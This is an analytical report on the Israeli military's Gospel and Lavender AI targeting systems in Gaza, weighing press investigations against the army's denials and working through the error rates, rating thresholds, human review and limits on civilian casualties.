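# Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems and Unit 8200's Arabic language model: what was reported and what is disputed

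## The reporting and the Gospel system

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used several artificial intelligence systems to help find places and people to attack. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from three investigations by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first, in November 2023, described the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other physical objects as targets. The second, in April 2024, described Lavender, which according to intelligence officers rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The third, in March 2025, described a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. The IDF acknowledges the Gospel and Lavender by name but rejects the investigations' account of how it uses them.

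The war followed an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed roughly 1,200 people by the Israeli government's count and took about 240 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion. By 23 November, Gaza's Hamas-run media office had counted 14,800 Palestinian dead.

A week later, +972 Magazine published the first of the three investigations, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Palestinian and Israeli journalists founded +972 as a nonprofit in 2010, and in 2014 it set up the Hebrew-language Local Call with a film-makers' group and a photographers' collective, according to Factifada's *Key Media Coverage*, an online chronology. Both outlets are left-wing; Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza* (2023) approvingly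 called them "progressive". Abraham discloses in the article that an Israeli strike killed 21 relatives of a close friend. This is relevant to judging the article but doesn't settle much about its reliability, because his sources came from inside Israeli intelligence and he could quote the army's own public statements for several of his main points.

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, developed the Gospel. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, drew this from posts on the army's website and found an early mention of the system in a 2020 innovation award. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, classes the Gospel and Lavender as decision-support systems, software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision but does not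 carry it out. The dispute is therefore about how much the person who receives the recommendation really decides.

### Running out of targets

The army increased its target production because it kept running short of targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks of the 2014 war, and again after ten days of the 2021 war. It had been striking 100 to 200 targets a day. According to the Jerusalem Post (2023), whose reporter visited the army's target bank a few months before the 2023 war, such shortages occurred because the army hit most of its best targets in the first days, and because Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, moved people and weapons out of their hiding places once the fighting started.

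In March 2019, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022), the Intelligence Directorate created a new body to fix this. English-language reports translate its name as the Targets Administrative Division, the Targeting Directorate or the Targets Center. It brought about 200 targeting soldiers from many sites into one place. Before that, The Jerusalem Post reported, a unit might call the air force on a special red telephone, and someone at the other end would write the details down by hand and type them into a different computer. Some of the later gain in speed therefore came from ordinary office reform and didn't depend on machine learning.

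The 2021 target shortage is hard to reconcile with the official account, since the division was by then two years old. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), partly reconciles the two. JINSA promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, and its account of the army's performance is mostly admiring. The assessment found that the IDF used up much of its prepared list in 2021 and then generated several hundred new targets within days. Both accounts could be true if many of the new targets were less important.

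### From raw data to a target file

Nobody outside the army knows exactly which data the Gospel uses. JINSA describes the raw material in general terms as billions of pieces of signals and other intelligence, gathered over several years from drones, F-35 aircraft and seismic monitors along the border, then moved into a single database that algorithms could process. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel that the data for the Gospel itself likely includes mobile phone messages, satellite imagery, drone footage and seismic readings.

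Other programs first collect and classify this material. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that the Gospel comes last in the chain. The NZ Herald reported that the Gospel sits on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms, and that soldiers use it to query a store of data the army calls "the pool". The newspaper said the software uses image recognition to compare years of satellite pictures of the same ground and pick out tiny changes that might indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel.

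Gospel produces a recommendation, often a set of coordinates. An intelligence analyst vets it and, if the analyst approves it, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. The division can then send it to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who receive it through an app called Pillar of Fire on army phones. The Jerusalem Post learned on its visit that "incriminating" a new target, which once took 24 hours, now takes three minutes.

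According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel lists structures and Lavender rates people, but the distinction is less clear in practice. Mimran included individual fighters among the Gospel's possible outputs, and +972 Magazine's sources said that it recommends the private homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. These homes are structures, but the reason for bombing one is the person who lives there.

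*Israel’s Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is unlikely that any army, even the IDF, has an AI sophisticated and autonomous enough to generate targets complete with estimates of civilian casualties. On that view, the press has mistaken an elaborate search tool for a more capable system.

### What the figures count

The best-known number comes from Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until January 2023. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that in the 2021 war "this machine" generated 100 new targets every day, half of which the army attacked, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before. The "machine" is the whole division, which he had just described as hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities", though people often quote the number as the output of the Gospel.

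The comparison of 100 targets a day with 50 a year is also the most flattering one available, implying a speed-up of about 730 times. Kochavi had told a conference in November 2022 that the army now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two", a speed-up of six to twelve times. The Jerusalem Post's figures imply a tenfold increase, from 10 targets in 10 days of work before 2019 to around 100 since. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the 2023 interview compares a day of war, when fighters reveal themselves by moving and firing, with a quiet year.

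Strikes are a separate count again. +972 Magazine collected totals for five campaigns, and the daily rates below follow by division.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The last row matches the army's announcement, carried in JNS's *IDF has struck 15,000-plus terror targets in first month of war* (2023). Its daily rate is roughly three times that of 2021. But these rates are not a reliable measure of AI's effect, because in 2012, seven years before the division existed, the army hit more targets per day than in 2021. Any air force with a full target list can strike fast for a week, but keeping up more than 400 targets a day for five weeks takes a very long list, a steady supply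 of new targets, or looser criteria for what counts as a target.

If the division kept up Kochavi's pace for all eleven days, it used software to produce 1,100 new targets, and the army struck about 550 of them, a little over a third of the 2021 total of 1,500. Brumfiel, citing press reports, gives approximately 200 for the Gospel alone, but that figure may well have nothing to do with the Gospel. It seems to come from a talk at Tel Aviv University by a Colonel Yoav, who commanded Unit 8200's AI centre. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported that he credited a bank of 200 new targets to AI tools built in the unit. The article listed the Gospel separately, as an earlier system that the new one joined. Ynetnews covered the same talk and did not mention the Gospel. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute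 at West Point, the US military academy, ties the 200 to the tool that had identified the leaders of Hamas missile units, and that tool looks for people.

### The testimony

Abraham interviewed seven people who worked in Israeli intelligence or had done so in the past, all of them anonymous. Some came from military intelligence and the air force and had taken part in operations in Gaza. The article's title comes from a former intelligence officer, who said the Gospel lets the army run a "mass assassination factory", with the emphasis "on quantity and not on quality". The officer added that a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, also made the factory comparison. He said staff worked from a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

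The sources sorted what the air force hits into four categories:

- **Tactical targets** are standard military ones, such as armed cells, weapons stores and rocket launchers.
- **Underground targets** are mainly tunnels, including tunnels beneath houses.
- **Power targets** are high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.
- **Family homes** are houses that the army destroys in order to kill one resident whom it suspects of being an operative.

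The army itself used the term "power targets", and by its own count they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. The purpose of these strikes is disputed. Three sources with experience of such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target.

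Abraham ties the Gospel most directly to the fourth category. His sources said that senior Hamas figures go into the tunnels when a war begins, and that the software makes it possible to find the homes of junior members in large numbers. The claim that the army could now mark the home of any operative, whatever his rank, is second-hand. It came from a security official who had worked on previous operations and who prefaced it with "to my understanding". A more favourable report in the Jerusalem Post also supports the shift towards lesser targets. Published before the war, it presented as an achievement that the division now had the resources to pursue a low-level militant from a clue as slight as a "green and orange wall".

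Each target file also gives the number of civilians the army expects a strike to kill, which this report calls the collateral damage number. Five sources confirmed that intelligence staff know this figure in advance for attacks on private homes. One source said that when the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", the army may strike every target whose file shows five or fewer expected civilian deaths. A commander who raises this limit releases a batch of files at once, and the batch is larger when the bank of files is larger. The Gospel's effect on civilians therefore depends heavily on the limit people set.

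### The army's account

The army at first boasted about the Gospel. A statement of 2 November 2023 said that the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Just Security, an American law and policy site, quotes the same statement on the work of "the IDF's target factory", so the army used the factory image before its critics did.

In June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a longer and much more guarded account, which it updated in October 2026. The IDF describes the Gospel as a "technical tool" that fuses data from separate datasets and suggests that an analyst focus on physical objects more likely to belong to an armed group. According to the IDF, the analyst then independently examines the basis for the suggestion, checks further sources where relevant, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence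 officer must approve the result, and a commander decides separately whether to strike. The IDF says the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

This reads like a retreat from the 2023 wording. The difference may partly be one of vocabulary. Under the army's procedures, a suggestion becomes a target only after a person approves it, and the 2023 statement could have used "target" loosely. The IDF also denies that the software selects strike targets autonomously, but Abraham's sources did not claim that about the Gospel. They described a human check and called it cursory. The two sides agree on the order of the steps but disagree about how carefully people carry them out, which a written procedure cannot settle.

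### No record of what was not a target

The most useful technical criticism comes from JINSA, which had little motive to embarrass the army. In 2021 it reported that the IDF had no data to teach its algorithms what is *not* a target, because nobody had kept records of the many candidates that analysts had examined and rejected over the years. JINSA was describing the army's target-finding AI in general, but Brumfiel, who interviewed Misztal, applies the criticism to the Gospel.

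Software trained on several hundred confirmed weapons stores might learn that they share certain features, such as vans arriving at night, few windows and a known militant's phone nearby. A bakery might have all three. If an analyst had once investigated such a bakery and dismissed it, that record would be the kind of example the software needs, because the bakery resembled a weapons store but wasn't one. Random innocent buildings are less useful because most look nothing like a weapons store, so they do little to help the software with difficult cases.

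The gap also makes the software hard to test. To measure how often it raises false alarms, the army needs a set of places it knows to be harmless, and the rejected files would have been the obvious first source. JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms improved as they found patterns in existing data. If only the accepted targets go back into the training data, the cycle can just as easily reinforce the software's mistakes.

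In principle, the army could fix this simply by keeping records of what analysts reject from now on. Misztal told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped it had done so. In its published account, the IDF describes the analyst's duty to check each suggestion but doesn't say how many are rejected.

### How many strikes began with the Gospel

An outsider would need that missing figure and several others to work out how many strikes began with a Gospel recommendation. The 15,000 targets of the first 35 days came from at least three sources. According to Zitun's *New Target Detection Capabilities Ease Advance of IDF Ground Forces*, the division entered the war with several thousand targets already identified. People may have found many of those without the Gospel. Other targets appeared during the fighting. In one case Zitun describes, a sensor detected an anti-tank squad preparing to fire, other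 intelligence units fixed its position within six minutes, and a jet then killed the squad. The rest were new targets from the division, where analysts work with several programs at once.

The army has published strike totals but has never said how many of those strikes originated with the Gospel. Brumfiel could not establish how many of the Gospel's targets the army had acted on, and as Sylvia notes, the IDF has given outsiders no access to the systems. A log of where each target file originated would show the Gospel's share, if the army keeps one. Without it, the strike totals are consistent with the Gospel having started most of the bombing or only a small part of it.

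## How Lavender rated people and what its error rate means

Intelligence officers have said how many targets Lavender marked and how often it was wrong, figures that nobody has given for the Gospel. Both figures appear in +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), the second of the three investigations, also by Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate human targets. All six are anonymous, and Fortune said in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) that it could not verify their accounts.

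The army needed the system because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians around. There were only a few dozen, and intelligence staff built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people. The army didn't know who most of them were because, according to a senior officer the article calls B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

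### From known militants to a rating

According to the officers, the army gave the software information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features these people had in common, then searched for the same features in the rest of the population. It drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target.

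The best-known examples of features come from *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book written under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that the author was the unit's commander, and Human Rights Watch identifies him as Yossi Sariel. The book contains a short guide to building a "target machine", which would raise a person's rating for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. People would choose the first features, and the machine would later find more on its own.

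The book does not mention Lavender, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that Lavender used these features. Some of them would also have worked badly in this war. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes. If Lavender treated a change of address as suspicious and nobody corrected for the evacuation, following the order would have raised the ratings of a large part of the population.

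The officers' claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim about Lavender | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| It played a central role in the bombing, especially early in the war | All six officers |
| It marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior | Four officers |
| The 37,000 was a peak, and the number changed with the threshold | One, the senior officer B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One, who had worked with the team that trained the system |
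| It marked some minors | One |
| It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | "Sources", number not given |
| A sample check found 90 percent of marks correct | "Sources", number not given; B. also cites internal checks |

The claim about civil defence workers is important, but it rests on one source. This is easy to miss in later summaries; Meyer, for instance, repeats the claim without mentioning that only one person made it. That person was at least in a good position to know.

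### Learning without confirmed civilians

The most useful technical description comes from a talk Colonel Yoav gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, in which he described a tool "for finding new terrorists". According to Human Rights Watch, the tool uses positive-unlabelled learning and is either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

Software that sorts people into two groups normally learns from confirmed examples of both, which here would mean known militants and known civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning instead uses a list of known militants and a large group of people who have not been classified, some of whom are also militants.

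Suppose 100 people share a certain combination of features and 80 of them are militants. If the army already knows one militant in four, about 20 of the 100 will be on its list. The software can count only those 20 as militants, so its raw score for the group is 20 percent. To get to 80, it has to multiply by four, a factor that depends on the total number of militants, which has to come from an outside estimate or further assumptions. If that total is wrong, all the ratings come out too high or too low, but their order stays the same. The ratings could therefore rank people correctly by how suspicious they look and still be a poor guide to the chance that a particular man is a militant. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak accordingly describes the rating as a statistical "likeness" to the known cases, converted to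 a scale of 1 to 100. Rehak is working from published reports, so his account doesn't independently confirm them.

The ranking can also be wrong. The calculation works only if the known militants are a representative sample of all militants, and B.'s remark suggests they weren't. If Israel had mainly watched senior figures, the software would have learned what a senior figure's phone records look like. It might then have given a low rating to a junior fighter who rarely made calls and a high rating to a busy official who coordinated ambulances. Human Rights Watch says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a fair worry about a group the army had barely tracked, but it is too harsh for the method in general, which can rank people well when the known cases are typical.

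Testing Lavender is also difficult. The army could withhold the status of some known militants from the software and see whether it marked them. But to measure false alarms, it would need a list of confirmed civilians. JINSA found a similar gap in the army's target-finding AI, which lacked a record of non-targets. Alternatively, the army could investigate, one by one, people the system has marked.

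### The check on several hundred people

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. Until then it had used the system only as an auxiliary tool. The army based its decision on a check by intelligence personnel, who manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that the system had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases.

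The 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of people marked by a system who really belong to the target group. A random sample is a sound way to estimate precision, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the reviewers knew who was really a militant. The reviewers checked Lavender's marks against the army's own intelligence, so both could contain the same mistake. The sources said, for example, that Lavender sometimes marked a man whose name and nickname were identical to an operative's. If the army's files had already confused the two men, a reviewer would have counted the mark as correct.

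Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake. The army knew little about junior members, so a reviewer might find nothing on a real one and record him as an error. The true error rate could therefore be above or below 10 percent. Above 10 percent seems more likely, because the reviewers presumably knew that the system had marked everyone in the sample, and people tend to trust a computer's output too much (automation bias).

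### What 10 percent amounts to

The calculations below are illustrations that combine the officers' figures with assumptions. They estimate the number of people wrongly marked, not the number killed. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the marked people it attacked.

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The sources said only that the sample contained several hundred people. If it contained 300, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the error rate could be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A sample of 500 would narrow the range to about 2,700 to 4,700. These ranges account for random sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewers.

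Accuracy across a whole population is a poor measure of a system that looks for a small group. If 33,300 of the people Lavender marked were militants, 3,700 were not, and the system missed nobody, Gaza had about 2.27 million non-members. Lavender's false-positive rate would then be 0.16 percent, or about one non-member in 600, and it would have classified 99.8 percent of Gaza's residents correctly. But a program that marked nobody would have been right about 98.5 percent of them, because very few residents are militants.

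The risk of error was also higher than average for some people. The sources said the system tended to wrongly flag people whose communications resembled militants', including police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. If a quarter of the 3,700 errors fell on a group of 10,000 such people, about one in eleven of them would be wrongly listed.

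B. said he trusted the statistical approach more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and the IDF maintains that its tools reduce the risk of errors in intelligence work. That may be true for any single judgement, but nobody has published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender to compare with the 10 percent.

The number of errors depends on the length of the list as well as the error rate. On an old-style list of 50 commanders, a 10 percent error rate means five wrong people. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that accuracy is not the same as restraint, because a more precise system can create the conditions for vastly more attacks. The arithmetic supports this point, but his larger claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI would require evidence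 about how the army would have bombed otherwise.

### Lowering the threshold

The sample measured Lavender's error rate at one rating threshold, but the army kept changing the threshold. "The numbers changed all the time," B. said. He said that on days without enough targets above the usual rating, the army attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting at the officers to bring more. Lowering the threshold made the system mark more people.

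Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so a larger share of them will usually be errors. Suppose 20,000 people are rated above 80, and a sample finds that 90 percent of them are correctly marked. Suppose the army then lowers the threshold to 70, which adds 17,000 people, of whom only 60 percent are militants.

| Rating | People marked | Militants | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
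| Above 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| 70 to 80 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 |

The error rate for the whole list is now 24 percent, but an officer who remembered the earlier sample would still think it was 10 percent. To know the new rate, the army would have to draw a new sample each time it changed the threshold significantly.

The figure of 3,700 has the same problem, because it multiplies an error rate from about the second week of the war by a peak list size that the sources did not date. The figure is sound if the army took its sample when the list was at its longest, but if the threshold was higher at the time of the sample, the peak list probably contained more than 3,700 errors.

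### Who counts as an operative

An error rate also depends on what the reviewers were asked to confirm, and +972 Magazine is inconsistent about this. It reports that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that 10 percent of the people marked were not members of Hamas's military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. Under the legal rule that the IDF cites, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, so the clerk's job alone would not make him one.

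The source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when it trained Lavender. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. He warned that this would make the system more likely to pick out other people with a "civilian communication profile". Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because a system trained to treat such people as operatives would give them high ratings.

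A loose definition of who counts as a member can also lower the reported error rate. Suppose reviewers using such a definition approve 270 of 300 sampled marks, and 30 of those 270 are police officers or civil defence workers. They will report 90 percent precision. Reviewers who count only the military wing will report 80 percent, which doubles the estimate of wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000 from 3,700 to 7,400, even though the software and the list are the same.

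B. said that the army's definition of an operative changed during the war. When the army defined the term more broadly, Lavender began to flag civil defence personnel and police officers, on whom, he said, "it would be a shame to waste bombs". He said such people help the Hamas government but don't really endanger soldiers. Another source asked whether a man who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, should count as an operative. The officers do not say which definition the reviewers of the sample used.

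### "Simply a database"

The IDF rejects this whole description. In April 2024 it told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972 Magazine, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a system, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also denied using any AI that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

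This last denial is hard to reconcile with what Colonel Yoav said in public 14 months earlier. His slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, show a machine that takes in data about existing Hamas operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Such a tool predicts, in the ordinary sense of the word, whether a person is a militant. He said the army had already used it in May 2021 and stressed that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions.

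However, the talk doesn't settle what Lavender is, because Colonel Yoav never named it. He was describing a tool from 2021, while +972 Magazine's sources said the army developed Lavender for the current war, so the tool he described may have been a predecessor. The army might also have stopped using the earlier tool, which would make the denial literally true. That would be a little odd, since a senior officer praised the tool only eight months before the war.

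Sariel's book is weaker evidence because it describes a proposal. He called human staff a "bottleneck" and wanted a machine that could produce "tens of thousands of targets", with people still deciding whether to attack. The book shows that the commander of Unit 8200 wanted a system like the one the officers describe. The unit had built something close to it by 2021, as the talk shows.

The army's more recent denials are narrower. The IDF's longer account, as updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and rejects the claim that its systems "autonomously select strike targets", but it does not repeat the flat denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. The army used similar wording that month in its reply to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* says consists almost entirely of interviews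 with anonymous intelligence officers and soldiers. The army said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. Both statements could be true even if software rated every person in Gaza, as long as a human made the final selection.

The army also complained that the people in the film had mostly seen only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process. That could seriously weaken what such witnesses say about the approval of strikes. It matters less for the 2024 account of Lavender's method, because rating and marking people happen in those early stages.

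The two descriptions of Lavender may be compatible, because a database that connects phone records, addresses and contacts can also store a predicted rating for each person. The IDF says that inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a terrorist whom the army may target, which implies that inclusion counts as some evidence. The disagreement is over whether the database contains software-generated ratings for people whom no analyst had ever classified. The army does not mention ratings in its longer account.

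## Human review and the bombing of homes

In response to criticism of Lavender, the IDF says that a suspect, like a building, goes through an analyst's independent check, an intelligence officer's approval and a commander's decision. It says the army must weigh the expected military advantage of every strike against the expected harm to civilians, and that its procedures forbid making this assessment for a whole category of targets at once.

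The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a much shorter process for suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the war. After the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale, they said, they had to treat a mark from Lavender almost as an order and didn't need to look at the intelligence behind it. They checked only that the person was a man, because neither Hamas nor Islamic Jihad has women in its military wing. B., the senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. If he heard a male voice, he had permission to bomb, subject to a check on civilian casualties.

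Listening to the voice on a phone would reveal that a militant had given it to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said such handovers happened often and caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The check would also pass any male police officer or civil defence worker whom Lavender had rated too highly.

The 10 percent error rate in the army's sample probably doesn't include the phone errors, because a file on a man's affiliation with Hamas doesn't show who currently has his phone.

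### Why the officers relied on it

One source defended the short check by saying that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, and he accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person. Another said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about an individual because "statistically it's fine".

B. trusted statistics over a bereaved soldier's judgement partly because he and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." A grieving soldier may well see militants everywhere, but the software took emotion out of only one step. People still set the rating threshold and the number of civilians they were willing to kill, and B. described the atmosphere at the time as "painful and vindictive".

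Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, points to automation bias, or too much trust in a computer's output, and cites research showing that the risk grows when time is short. This bias may explain why the army trusted Lavender so quickly after one good sample. It doesn't really describe B.'s behaviour, because he had no contrary information to ignore. Training him to be more sceptical of software would have changed little while the protocol required him to check only for a man's voice.

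### Waiting for the target to come home

Israeli surveillance could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", used that link to follow thousands of people at once. When a tracked person entered his home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers said the army attacked homes partly because men were easier to find there. They agreed with the army that Hamas places military assets among civilians, but said no military activity was taking place in these houses.

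At first, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking programs, including all members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. The army could have listed many of those people without Lavender. One source said that within weeks the programs were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. Another source entered about 1,200 people in one day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

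The officers disagree about how long this lasted. E., another of the six, said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, so his account leaves almost no time for the process his colleagues described. He probably put the end too early. In a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported an order of 5 November that tightened the limit on civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. The army would have had little reason to issue it if those strikes had already ended.

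Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. Their article describes a method similar to "Where's Daddy?", though it doesn't name that system. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and, when the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded his calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to work out whether they had found the wanted man. This could be a much better check than listening for a male voice.

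### The bomb and the limit on civilian deaths

Three sources told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided "dumb" bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones. A junior militant was therefore safer in a high-rise, because hitting a single floor took a guided bomb. If the building had only a few floors, the army could destroy all of it.

The IDF told the Guardian that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that its aircraft calculate a release point to drop them precisely, and that the "clear majority" of its munitions are guided. In December 2023, CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45 percent were unguided, which would leave a small majority guided. Kingsley's sources said that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones.

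Using a guided bomb makes less difference when the target is a family house. On 10 October 2023 a guided one-ton bomb hit the three-storey building where Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, was visiting his siblings. It killed him and 20 of his relatives, including a two-month-old baby.

The number of expected civilian deaths officers could accept depended on the target's rank. For a junior militant, one of +972 Magazine's sources put the limit at 20 and another at 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, dropped to five and then rose again. Kingsley traced the limit through a series of orders.

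| Date | Limit on civilians endangered by air strikes |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Often none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more per strike |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October | A further limit of 500 a day for all strikes together |
| 10 October | Daily limit removed |
| 5 November | Special permission needed for more than ten, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat |
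| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all such strikes, except on the most senior commanders |

Military protocol had four risk levels, with limits of zero, five, ten and 20 civilian deaths. B.'s figure of five matches one of these limits, but his figure of 15 does not. The 15 may have been a local limit, or he may have misremembered.

The numbers were far higher for senior commanders. Four officers told Kingsley that the army occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. By comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero.

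The army acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

### Who was in the house

A limit of 20 protects civilians only if officers know how many people are in the building. Kingsley cites 17 soldiers and officials who said officers routinely relied on a rough model to estimate this. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the surrounding neighbourhood.

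The model undercounted occupants when people fled to a relative's house instead of leaving the neighbourhood. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. If 80 percent of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have estimated that about three people remained in the house. There were 52 when the army bombed it on 16 November. The army said it was targeting a tunnel. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

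A soldier described a similar formula to The Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald carried in December 2024. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, and the program showed a green light for any building with an estimated occupancy of 25 percent or less. A percentage is a strange threshold because 25 percent occupancy means four people in a building with 16 residents but 50 in a building with 200. The soldier said the formula did not account for phones that had run out of power or children who had no phones.

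The target could also leave before the bomb fell. +972 Magazine's sources said this happened several times because officers did not check the target's location in real time. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the army bombed a building to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. The strike killed two women but not the money changer, who had already left.

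These errors compound. If 90 percent of the marked men are militants, 90 percent still have their phones, and 90 percent are still at home when the bomb lands, about 73 percent of strikes will hit a militant. Only the first figure comes from the officers. The other two are guesses to show the effect.

Eleven officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in reviews after a strike.

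### How far other accounts agree

The two American investigations support the claim that some officers hardly checked Lavender's identifications, but also show that practice varied. Three officers told Kingsley that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. In other units, officers wanted to overhear the man talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The army replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

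According to The Washington Post, the army originally required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked with no corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so the 20 seconds B. reported was probably typical of certain units and weeks, not of the whole army.

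All these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one news organisation. But The New York Times and The Washington Post drew on many more people than the six officers, and the Times confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content.

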